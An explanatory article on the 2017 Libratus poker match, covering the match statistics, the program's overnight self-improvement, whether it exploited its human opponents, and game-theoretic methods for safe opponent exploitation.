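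Since 80,000 hands had not settled the first match, Sandholm and the players agreed on 120,000, or 30,000 for each human. The humans played two hands at a time from 11 a.m. until about 7 p.m. At 1,500 hands a day, each of them had to finish a hand about every 19 seconds, even if they took no breaks.

To reduce luck, the organizers divided the humans into pairs and dealt mirrored cards. If one player had a pair of aces against Libratus's kings, the partner had the kings against Libratus's aces, with the same shared cards. One partner played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room. Mirroring cancels some of the luck of the deal, but not the luck of a bluff that runs into a strong hand. It also means that two hands count as only one measurement. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the overall improvement as modest.

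The humans shared $200,000 whether they won or lost, and did not risk their own money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the last-placed player. If the split was proportional, as in 2015, Kim received about $74,000 and Les the minimum. The payment scheme gave each player a reason to play well but no financial reason to help the others, since a larger share for one meant less for the rest.

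In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Brown describes the human players studying and planning together throughout the event. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which he recalls giving them, at the end of each day, a log of every hand Libratus had held. In an ordinary game, Brown estimates, players show their cards in perhaps a third of hands. With the logs, the humans could check which hands Libratus had bluffed with and how often. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, they analyzed the day's games every night but never found a consistent way to win.

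The logs and the teamwork make the humans' defeat stronger evidence than a loss in an ordinary casino game would be. But the schedule may have worked against them, since people, unlike a program, tire over 20 days of play.

### The result

Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips over 120,000 hands. That is $14.72 a hand, or 0.147 of the $100 big blind. This equals 147 mbb/game, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, as Communications of the ACM correctly reported. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) gave the rate as 14.7 big blinds "per game", which would have put Libratus more than $176 million ahead. GeekWire repeated the mistake.

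The news report *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros* lists each player's losses, which add up exactly to the total.

| Player | Chips lost | Loss in mbb/game |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | $85,649 | 29 |
| Daniel McAulay | $277,657 | 93 |
| Jimmy Chou | $522,857 | 174 |
| Jason Les | $880,087 | 293 |
| All four | $1,766,250 | 147 |

### How much could have been luck?

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, the probability that luck alone would produce a margin at least this large between equally good players. That p-value puts the margin about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the standard error, which measures the typical effect of luck on the average, was about 40 mbb/game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), which introduced a later poker program called ReBeL, lists the standard error as 39. The 95% confidence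 interval therefore runs from roughly 70 to 225 mbb/game. The match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than this team, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain.

The standard error also implies that the result of a single hand typically swings by about 14 big blinds, nearly a hundred times Libratus's average win per hand. Over a day of 6,000 hands, luck would typically move the total by more than $100,000. Libratus won about $88,000 a day on average, so it would still lose about one day in five. This may be why the humans expected to win halfway through the match, as McAulay told CNN (2017), although TribLive reports that they never led as a team.

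The individual results are about twice as uncertain, because each comes from only a quarter of the hands. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* reports that Libratus's margin over Kim was 29, with a standard error of about 78. If the same error applies to the others, Les and Chou lost by more than luck can easily explain, but McAulay's loss was only 1.2 standard errors and Kim's was less than half of one. Mirroring doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the luck of the deal cancels only when both partners' results are added together. Libratus finished ahead of each human in chips, as Brown and Sandholm write, but its margin over Kim is weak evidence that it was the better player.

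The humans revised their strategy as they studied, and Libratus added to its own overnight, so the 147 is an average over a changing contest. All these figures, however, rest on the assumption that the hands were independent samples from a contest that never changed. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge in a note that both sides adapted, and say they included the confidence figures to give some intuition for the game's variance.

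Links between hands could make the real uncertainty smaller or larger than estimated. Mirroring probably makes it smaller, because cards that help Libratus against one partner tend to hurt it against the other. Adaptation could make it larger. If the humans found a weakness one evening and used it all the next day, that day's results would tend to rise together, and 6,000 hands would provide less evidence than 6,000 independent ones. But the overall result would stay significant at the 95% level unless the real standard error reached about 75, nearly double the estimate. The independence assumption is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact p-value, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Libratus was ahead.

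This match gave a clearer result than the first, more because of the larger margin than the extra hands. Playing 50% more hands reduces the standard error by only 18%, and a margin of 147 mbb/game would have been significant over 80,000 hands too. Better statistical methods could have helped far more. One such method, AIVAT, uses a program's known strategy and its estimates of each situation to subtract much of the luck from the results. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85% in DeepStack's games against professionals, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. Libratus's margin of 147 mbb/game comes from the raw chip count, without this kind of correction.

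Brown and Sandholm call the result "a massive and unambiguous victory". Top humans have beaten each other at similar rates, but over far fewer hands. Ganzfried cites a 15,000-hand match that Kim won by 139 mbb/game and another that Polk won by 247. If luck had the same effect per hand in those matches as in the Libratus match, the standard error over 15,000 hands is more than 110 mbb/game.

*Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) reports that a version of Libratus called Lengpudashi won a second, smaller exhibition in Hainan, China, in April 2017, beating six players by $792,327 over 36,000 hands. If the blinds were the same as in the first match, the margin was 220 mbb/game, about three standard errors from zero.

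### Tests against Baby Tartanian8

The match tested only the complete program against people, so it cannot show which parts of Libratus mattered. The best evidence on that comes from games in which Brown and Sandholm tested four versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their winning program from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The margins of error are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
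|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with postprocessing | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving, as in the match | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone did no better than the older program. Postprocessing here means adjusting the strategy in the last two rounds, for example by deleting low-probability actions. Brown and Sandholm say this helps against programs that do not adapt but makes play more exploitable. The version that played the humans did not use postprocessing in those rounds.

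Nested solving made a much bigger difference. The full version improved on the plain blueprint by 71 mbb/game. The combined margin of error is about ±32, so the gain is well beyond what luck would explain. Some of it could have come from bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to round, so the researchers also tested a version that used only bet sizes already in Baby Tartanian8's strategy. That version did almost as well as the full one, so the gain came mainly from playing the last two rounds better and hardly at all from the rounding.

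It is reasonable to think the same was true against the humans, though nobody played the blueprint alone against them. Sandholm said after the match that the humans had started making more aggressive moves early in the hand, and he thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus had the advantage. That fits the test results, but Baby Tartanian8 played a fixed strategy while the humans were looking for weaknesses, so each part may have contributed a different amount in the match.

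Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/game, a large margin by the standards of the time. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24. The humans lost to Libratus by 147, but they and Baby Tartanian8 could have had quite different weaknesses, so the larger loss doesn't show that the humans were worse than Baby Tartanian8.

### The worst-case opponent

Neither the match nor the games against Baby Tartanian8 measured Libratus's exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly for the full game.

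Lisý and Bowling (2016), however, found a minimum for several leading programs of the time in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, using a search method called local best response. The search can look up what the program being tested would do with any hand. It starts by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely, then updates the probabilities after each of the program's actions. On its own turn, it estimates the value of each available action by assuming that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again.

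For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the search would win 40% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is then worth 40 chips. Suppose also that if the search bets 100, the program folds 60% of the time, and the search wins 20% of the time when the program calls. Folds contribute 60 chips on average. When the program calls, the search either wins 200 chips or loses 100, for an average loss of 40. Calls happen 40% of the time, so they subtract 16 chips. The bet is worth 44 chips, so the search bets. A real best response would also plan for later bets, so it would win at least as much on average. The search's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

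The table shows how many mbb/game the search won. In the last two columns, it could bet only in the last two rounds.

| Program tested | Search may only fold or call | Search may also bet the pot or everything | Search has 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
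| Program without card grouping | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the top three programs were within 24 mbb/game of one another. Yet all four competition programs could lose more than 3,000 mbb/game, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand. Most of these losses came from grouping cards, since the search could win heavily even with bets that the programs were almost certainly designed to handle. The last program in the table, which played with half the usual number of chips, grouped no cards but was designed for only a few bet sizes. It did well against the search until the search used other sizes.

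Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8 because its developers could not support the evaluation before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable, since it had to use purification (always playing the most likely action) to fit within the competition's storage limit. Libratus's victory over Baby Tartanian8 is therefore poor evidence that Libratus was hard to exploit.

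Brown and Sandholm don't report a local-best-response test of Libratus. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* gives results of this test for DeepStack and ReBeL but leaves Libratus's entry blank. Testing Libratus this way would have taken a lot of computation, but it was possible. Lisý and Bowling say the method works with programs that solve subgames during play, and estimate that trying *n* bet sizes takes about *n* + 1 times the computation of playing normally.

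Libratus would probably have done much better against local best response than the programs in the table, because it solved the last two rounds without grouping cards and worked out a new reply to each bet instead of rounding it. DeepStack, which also solves subgames during play, beat this search in all four versions of the test in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. But beating the search is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. The program without card grouping won 536 mbb/game from it when bets were limited, even though an exact best response using the same bets would have won 90 from the program. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) also found that, in a simplified version of hold'em, the search achieved only 65% of the possible winnings against a player who acted at random.

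Outside researchers cannot run these tests on Libratus. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money, and they judged that the risks of releasing it outweighed the benefits. They published pseudocode for the main components, which helps others rebuild the methods but not check the program that played the match. They also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company that Sandholm founded and in which both had a stake.

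Researchers have therefore had to compare Libratus with later programs through common opponents, which can give conflicting answers. ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/game, compared with Libratus's 63. Against Kim, ReBeL won 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands, compared with Libratus's 29, but the standard errors are about 70 and 78, so this difference could be luck.

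## Did Libratus exploit the habits of its human opponents?

According to Brown and Sandholm, Libratus did not, "to a first approximation", exploit its opponents. The players suspected during the match that it did, and the claim still appears in some later accounts. The disagreement comes partly from using "exploit" in three different senses. A program can model a person's mistakes and play against them, which is opponent exploitation in the technical sense. It can benefit from weaknesses that most people share, without modelling anyone. Or it can use its opponents' moves to find and repair weaknesses in its own strategy. Libratus repaired its own strategy every night and hardly modelled its opponents. It probably also benefited from weaknesses that most people share, though nobody knows how much.

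### Playing against one person's mistakes

To exploit someone, a program needs a record of how that person plays, such as how often they fold to a large bet. In *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that Libratus did not look at statistics about its opponents. During a hand, it used only its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It never used the humans' private cards, even when they were revealed. The developers had also agreed with the players that Libratus would ignore how long a human took to act, though the humans were free to use Libratus's timing. Sandholm and Brown consider using such cues a form of exploitation. Their answer about statistics was slightly too broad, because the program did count bet sizes for its overnight repairs.

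Sandholm's group already had methods for combining equilibrium play with a model of the opponent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, he says he chose not to use them because the human players had few weaknesses and were leading experts in counter-exploitation.

In the one-bet game, for example, a bettor who bluffs with every worthless hand profits from a caller who always folds, but does worse than at equilibrium once the caller starts calling. A caller might even fold for a while to encourage these bluffs, then start calling. Four professionals who studied the program's hands every evening were well placed to do something similar. Brown and Sandholm note that only one conservative family of exploitation methods avoids this risk.

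In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown describes the aim as an equilibrium strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. By contrast, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that exploits its opponents by studying their past hands. Libratus allowed for opponents' mistakes in subgame solving, but much more narrowly, since it considered only the current hand and treated every opponent the same way.

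### How the overnight repairs worked

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets to sizes it had already solved, which made its replies slightly wrong. The self-improver addressed this by solving for more bet sizes. Solving for every possible bet in advance would have taken far too long, so the program used the humans' bets to choose which other sizes to solve.

Each day, Libratus took the bet sizes that the four humans together had used most in the first betting round and ranked them by both frequency and distance from the nearest size on its menu. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplied the two numbers. A raise made 400 times and $50 from the nearest size would score 20,000, while one made 1,000 times but only $5 away would score 5,000. The rarer raise would come first because rounding it caused a larger error each time.

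The program then picked three sizes, since the supercomputer could typically solve about three to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. For each one, it computed a strategy for play after the bet, using a method similar to subgame solving. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that big holes sometimes took more than a day to fix. If the strategy had settled enough by morning, the program added it to the blueprint. From then on, Libratus used it whenever a human bet that size or one close to it, as Brown and Sandholm explain in their short description of the program.

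The repairs used the sizes of the humans' bets but not the hands they bet with. Libratus computed good strategies for both players, so its replies were suited to an opponent who used the bet well. If the humans had been making a certain raise with far too many weak hands, an exploiting program would have searched for the reply that earned the most against those hands. Libratus would have computed a reply to someone who made the same raise with the right hands, and would have won from the humans' mistake only what a sound strategy wins anyway.

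Brown and Sandholm call the repairs "universal", meaning they work against all opponents. In his 2017 talk, Sandholm said that the repairs moved Libratus closer to equilibrium, whereas modelling an opponent produces a strategy specific to that opponent. This describes the replies fairly, but which replies Libratus computed depended on the four people it played. If an opponent had preferred other bet sizes, Libratus would still have rounded those bets as it originally did.

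The ranking also did not depend on whether a bet was making money. Under the criteria in the journal article, a bet that the humans made out of habit and lost money on could qualify as easily as a profitable one. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Sandholm described the program more narrowly, saying it analyzed holes that the professionals had "identified and exploited".

One form of repair came closer to exploitation. It assumed that an opponent who bet would always use the new bet size. The usual form let the opponent choose between the new size and a default size, so it could allow for someone who used the new size with only some hands. The assumption would be correct for a player who raised to $275 with every hand worth raising. But if the player raised to $275 with weaker hands and to $300 with strong ones, a raise to $275 would indicate a weaker hand than Libratus assumed,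 and its reply could be wrong.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that people could see this second form as riskier and "even exploitative". As a safeguard, Libratus used it only when the opponent bet that size most of the time. Its play therefore depended to some extent on the opponent's habits, which may be why Brown and Sandholm say "to a first approximation". But even these repairs relied only on bet sizes, not on any estimate of whether someone bluffed or folded too often.

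### Why the players thought it was studying them

During the match, Chou said that whenever the humans found a weakness, Libratus learned from them and the weakness disappeared the next day (*Ai poker tournament cmu libratus vs human losing*). In the same article, Les described how the team relentlessly attacked specific vulnerabilities, but "these leaks" slowly disappeared after a few days. The players suspected that the researchers were changing the program by hand at night. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker* quotes Kim as saying halfway through the match that it felt as if Libratus could see the human player's cards. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), some players thought it might be playing differently against each of them, and others thought it was adapting to their styles as they played.

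The overnight repairs could easily have made Libratus seem to exploit its opponents' habits. When the humans found a bet that Libratus handled badly, they told each other and used it more often, which moved it up the program's list of bets to repair. A day or more later, Libratus had a better reply to that bet. The players might have seen much the same thing, a profitable bet suddenly failing, if Libratus had been modelling them instead.

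Luck probably added to the impression. It had a large effect on each day's total, and any particular bet came up in only some of the day's hands, so a bet could look profitable one day and fail the next even if the program hadn't changed. Kim allowed for this after the match, telling Aupperlee that each supposed hole had either never existed or been patched. The players also lacked the software that tracks opponents' statistics in online poker. McAulay told Engadget that without those numbers, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not", and that the players were never sure whether Libratus was folding less.

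At least one of the humans' failed plans can be explained without the self-improver. After six days, the humans had cut Libratus's lead to within $50,000. That night they decided to reraise with every hand, using a bet size they had reason to think would work well. They tried it all the next day, and it backfired. Engadget credits the overnight repairs with stopping such attacks from succeeding for long, but a repair made in response to this plan could not have taken effect until the morning after that. Libratus might already have repaired that bet size if the humans had used it before. But reraising with bad hands also tends to lose money against any sound strategy, even one that ignores who is betting. Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky.

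### How much did the repairs help?

None of Brown and Sandholm's published tests measures the effect of the self-improver on its own. Their experiments in small games tested subgame solving, and the matches against Baby Tartanian8 compared the blueprint with versions that added postprocessing or nested solving.

Libratus did win faster later in the match. It led by $50,000 after six days, or about 14 mbb/game at 6,000 hands a day, and won about 204 mbb/game over the remaining 84,000 hands. If luck had the same effect throughout, the difference is a little over two standard errors. However, the humans were unusually close after the sixth day, so dividing the match there exaggerates the change.

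The humans' own play may also have got worse. Near the end, Kim told Engadget about making a lot of big mistakes the previous day out of frustration, and by then the players planned to rush through the remaining hands. The higher win rate could have come from the repairs, tired and discouraged opponents, luck, or a mix of these.

The closest indirect evidence comes from the small-game experiment. Solving for a missing bet size, instead of rounding it, removed more than 90% of the exploitability. Each overnight repair probably helped much less, because Libratus's early menu already had many bet sizes.

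A direct test would compare two copies of Libratus against the same opponents, with only one copy receiving the repairs. But if the repairs raised the win rate by 20 mbb/game, each copy would have to play about 3.6 million hands for the difference to reach two standard errors, unless the researchers used a method such as AIVAT to remove some of the luck. It would be more practical to repair a strategy in a small game and measure its exploitability before and after.

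### Overbets and the weaknesses people share

The overbet, a bet larger than the pot, is the strongest evidence that Libratus profited from a common human weakness. Sandholm and Brown said on Reddit that humans typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, whereas Libratus could bet anywhere from a tenth of the pot to 20 times its size. According to Engadget, Libratus also successfully used other moves that poker books discourage, such as limping (opening by only calling the big blind).

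Dharna and colleagues quote Brown's description of how the professionals reacted to the overbets. A player might have the second-best possible hand when Libratus bet its whole stack into a pot of only $100 or $200, and would then sit for five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best hand or was bluffing. Brown took the experts' struggle as a sign that the program was playing well.

Brown says top players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. After the match, the professionals said they would use overbets more, and overbetting has since become much more popular in high-stakes poker. The earlier neglect of overbets looks like a weakness that much of the poker world shared.

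Overbets can be profitable without that weakness, however. In the one-bet game with a bet of *b* times the pot, calling wins 1 + *b* times the pot against a bluff and loses *b* times the pot against the best hand, so the caller breaks even when bluffs make up *b*/(1 + 2*b*) of all bets. Bluffing breaks even when the caller calls with probability 1/(1 + *b*). The table gives the equilibrium for four bet sizes, with the bettor still equally likely to have the best hand or a worthless one.

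| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Chance of a call | Bettor's average return, in pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | 0.67 |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 20 times the pot | 49% | 5% | 0.98 |

With a bet of 20 times the pot, the bettor wins nearly the whole pot on average, even though the caller plays perfectly. Real poker is less favourable to overbets because the caller may also have the best hand, so Brown stresses making them in the right situations and with the right balance of hands.

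The example also shows that a decision can be difficult even when the choice does not affect the player's expected winnings. If the bettor bluffs in exactly the right proportion, the caller earns the same on average by calling or folding. A professional may spend five minutes on that choice, but the bet has already reduced what the caller can expect from either option. To do worse than a perfect player, the human must make a real mistake, such as folding a hand strong enough to call at a profit. Unfamiliar bets probably caused some mistakes of this kind, but Brown and Sandholm do not estimate how much of Libratus's margin came from these mistakes.

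The humans may also have lost money by making too few overbets. Kim, quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, said that most people use only one or two bet sizes while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15, which would be far too complicated for a human to do correctly. Part of the weakness may therefore be a limit on what people can calculate, which is harder to change than a habit. Right after the match, the players doubted that they could copy some of Libratus's seemingly random play, but Sandholm later said on the podcast that top humans were adopting its "Martian" strategies.

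Under one useful definition, a program exploits a weakness only if it would have played differently against someone without it. By that definition, Libratus benefited from the humans' inexperience with overbets but did not exploit it. It computed its overbets without any information about how people handle them, so it would have made the same bets against a player who handled them perfectly.

If exploitation meant any profit from predictable human mistakes, almost any strategy that beats people would qualify, including one fixed years in advance. The term would then no longer distinguish Libratus from a program that tracks each player's errors, though that distinction may not matter to someone who loses money to either.

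People also contributed more to the overbets than some accounts suggest. Sandholm says on the podcast that the menu of bets was based largely on how humans and other programs had played. The computer did not invent the huge bet, but it worked out when to make one and with which hands.

### How later accounts tell the story

Some of the confusion comes from the original publication. A summary that *Science* printed with Brown and Sandholm's article lists "learning from its opponent" among the program's methods. Libratus did learn from its opponents' bet sizes, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that it learned their weaknesses. eTeknix's *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros* made that mistake, reporting that Libratus based decisions on flaws it found in its opponents' game. The article then quoted the university's press release, which explains that the flaws were in Libratus's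 own strategy.

Communications of the ACM wrote that Libratus constantly evaluated the success of its strategies and changed unproductive ones. The article describes no such evaluation during the match. Regret does measure how well actions perform, but Libratus computed it from simulated hands, not from its results against the professionals. Big Think's claim that Libratus learned the game by playing humans is wrong too, because the blueprint existed before the match began.

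Dharna and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) wrongly calls Libratus "neural-network-based". *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) also wrongly credits the victory to Deep CFR, a neural-network method that Brown and others introduced the year after the match.

Dharna and colleagues also present Libratus as evidence that a strong enough AI system will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game. Brown's account supports their claim that the overbets surprised experts and changed how they played, but neither his account nor the journal article suggests that Libratus found a pattern in what people expected. Libratus had no data on human expectations, and its strategy would have been the same if everyone had expected overbets. Dharna and colleagues add that learning poker required the program to model other players implicitly. This is true only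 in the sense that self-play needs a second player, which in this case was Libratus itself.

Plaat's *Learning to Play* is closer to the original article. It describes the overnight repairs correctly, notes that Libratus did not use deep reinforcement learning, and says that CFR programs do not exploit weak play as a human would. The last point is right if "exploit" means adjusting to an opponent's mistakes, though a CFR strategy can still profit from them. *Playing the Player* (2025) describes Libratus as optimized for theoretical, defensive play instead of adaptive exploitation. "Defensive" fits the goal of being hard to beat but could mislead readers about the style of play, because Sandholm and Brown said that Libratus seemed more passive than humans in some situations and far more aggressive in others.

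## What does exploiting an opponent gain, and what does it risk?

In the one-bet game, a bettor who plays the equilibrium, bluffing with half of the worthless hands, earns 0.75 however often the caller calls. Suppose the caller is too cautious and calls only 30% of bets. Bluffing with every worthless hand would then earn 0.85, because each extra bluff takes the pot 70% of the time. But bluffing that often earns only 0.50 if the caller switches to calling every bet.

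| How often the caller calls | Equilibrium earns | Always bluffing earns | Gain | Loss if the caller starts calling every bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% of the time | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 45% of the time | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The possible loss depends only on how far the bettor departs from equilibrium, but the gain also depends on the size of the caller's mistake. If the caller calls with probability *c*, below one half, the gain is 1 − 2*c* times the possible loss. A more careful bettor could cut both the gain and the possible loss to a fifth by bluffing with 60% of the worthless hands. Against the caller who calls 30% of the time, bluffing more than the equilibrium amount raises the bettor's expected winnings only if the chance that the caller has already switched to always calling is below 2/7, or about 29%.

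Small mistakes are also harder to detect. The bettor needs about 25 bets before a calling rate of 30% is two standard errors from 50%, and about 400 for a rate of 45%.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) derives the exact tradeoff between exploiting an opponent and playing safely in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. The player starts with a belief about what the opponent will do. If the player changes strategy to miss out on less payoff when the belief is right, they miss out on at least that much more when it is wrong.

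### Which mistakes equilibrium play punishes

Equilibrium play automatically profits from some mistakes but not others. A bettor who checks the best hand against an equilibrium caller gives up 0.5, as an earlier example showed, but one who bluffs too often or too rarely gives up nothing. The only mistakes a caller can make in this game are calling too often or too rarely, and neither gives up anything against an equilibrium bettor.

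An equilibrium strategy generally gains when an opponent chooses an action that earns less against it than another would, but not when the opponent plays equally good actions in the wrong proportions. Poker offers many chances to make both mistakes. Folding the best possible hand costs money against anyone, while bluffing slightly too often in a close situation may cost nothing until the opponent starts calling more.

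A player can also make mistakes on purpose to lure an opponent into exploiting them. While the bettor plays the equilibrium, a caller can fold to every bet for an hour without lowering their expected winnings. If the bettor responds by always bluffing, the caller loses 0.25 a hand until they switch to calling every bet, and then wins 0.25 a hand until the bettor notices. Sandholm called this the problem of being taught and exploited.

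### From a model to a counter-strategy

Poker programs were modelling their opponents long before Libratus. In *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (1998), Billings, Papp, Schaeffer and Szafron described how their program Loki kept a weight for each pair of private cards an opponent might hold. After every action, it adjusted the weights based on how often that opponent had folded, called and raised before. A raise from a cautious player therefore shifted the weights further towards strong hands than the same raise from someone who raised often.

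The obvious next step after modelling an opponent is to compute a best response to the model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), tested this in two-player limit hold'em. They watched each of seven programs play, typically for 5 million hands, counted its actions in an abstraction of the game, and computed the best response to those frequencies.

Each response worked very well against the opponent it was built for. One beat a program called PsOpti4 by 137 mbb/game, where the previous best was 75. Against other opponents the responses usually lost, sometimes heavily. A60 was so weak that the response built for it won 2,170 mbb/game, yet all six responses built for other programs lost to A60.

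The researchers' alternative, the restricted Nash response, allows for a model of the opponent that is only partly right. To find it, they solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. A random draw before each hand decides which, and only the opponent learns the result. The solution ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 to a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

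In the one-bet game, suppose that under the model, the caller calls 30% of bets. As long as *p* is below 5/7, the caller can call often enough when free to choose to bring the overall rate up to 50%, so the bettor stays at the equilibrium. Above 5/7, the overall rate stays below 50% even if the caller always calls when free to choose, so the bettor should bluff with every worthless hand. This is the same threshold as before, since a 5/7 chance that the model holds leaves a 2/7 chance that it does not. Full poker has an enormous number of these switching points at different values of *p*, so raising *p* moves the strategy gradually from equilibrium towards a best response.

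Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the model. Varying *p* therefore traces the best available trade-off between profit and exploitability. The curves they plotted rise steeply at first and then flatten, so a player near the top can become far less exploitable by giving up a little profit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports one such curve, measured in Leduc hold'em against an opponent who calls much too often. With *p* at 0.5, the response had 46% of the best response's gain and 6% of its exploitability.

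For the full game of limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose each *p* so that the response would be exploitable for about 100 mbb/game within the abstraction. The table gives winnings in mbb/game for five of the seven opponents. The last two columns average each response's results against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Opponent modelled | Near-equilibrium program wins | Restricted response wins | Best response wins | Restricted response, average | Best response, average |
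|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 57 | −14 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | 58 | −11 |

The first two columns of results show how much equilibrium play can fail to win. Against A60, the near-equilibrium program won only about 4% of what a best response won, though it won more than half against S1399, which was itself an attempt at equilibrium. The restricted responses recovered much of the difference and still did reasonably well against the other opponents. But the near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so a restricted response built for the wrong opponent was, on the whole, no better than playing without a model of the opponent.

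The researchers then gave a program four counter-strategies and let it choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands, based on which was winning. With restricted responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium program, even against two competition programs that none of the counter-strategies had been designed to beat. With best responses, it did poorly against those two. These matches are better evidence for exploitation than the table, because a player rarely has a model of its exact opponent. They also suggest that programs from different developers shared at least some weaknesses.

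With a single *p*, a program relies equally on every part of its model, even though it may have seen an opponent's opening bet thousands of times and a reraise on the last card only twice. Johanson and Bowling's method in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* can use a different *p* at each decision, so the response relies on the model where there is evidence and guards against any possible play where there is little evidence.

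### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits how much a player can lose but still accepts some risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that no program could exploit opponents while guaranteeing itself the value of the game, but they later disproved this (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). Their disproof, in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), relies on what they call gifts.

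An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player can add up these gifts and later risk up to the total by departing from equilibrium. If the departure goes wrong, the player loses at most what the opponent gave away earlier, so the expected result over the whole match is still at least the value of the game. Safe exploitation is impossible if the opponent never gives gifts.

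In the one-bet game, the caller can sometimes exploit the bettor safely, but the bettor can never safely exploit the caller. Suppose the caller suspects that the bettor never bluffs and wants to fold to every bet. Always folding risks 0.25 a hand, since a bettor who always bluffs would earn 1 instead of 0.75. If the bettor once checks the best hand, that gift of 0.5 covers the risk of two hands of folding. Against an equilibrium bettor, the caller does equally well at any calling frequency, so the caller never gives a gift, and the bettor cannot safely exploit even a caller who folds every time.

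The total measures expected rather than actual winnings. Winning a large pot because the right card came adds nothing to it, since the opponent may have played perfectly. The method therefore differs from the common habit among gamblers of playing loosely with the night's winnings.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in when they risk the gifts they have accumulated. One plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against its model of the opponent until its gifts cover the full risk of a best response to that model. Another starts exploiting as soon as it has any gifts, but never risks more than it has accumulated. An older method by McCracken and Bowling also adjusted how much risk it allowed after each round, but its guarantee held only for a game repeated forever.

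These algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of whatever strategy the program already has. The program may then exploit its opponent as long as it never falls below that floor. This makes the method usable in larger games, but a low floor gives little protection. A program that could already lose 1,000 mbb/game would count as "safe" while losing that much.

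Libratus similarly accounts for what it gains from an opponent's mistakes, but only within a single hand and without modeling the opponent. Safe exploitation adds up these gains across hands and risks them on a guess about how a particular opponent plays.

### Exploitation during search

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OX-Search, which keeps the limits that safe subgame solving puts on each of the opponent's hands but changes the solver's objective. OX-Search maximizes the average improvement over the blueprint, weighting each hand by its probability under the opponent model, whereas Maxmargin maximizes the smallest improvement.

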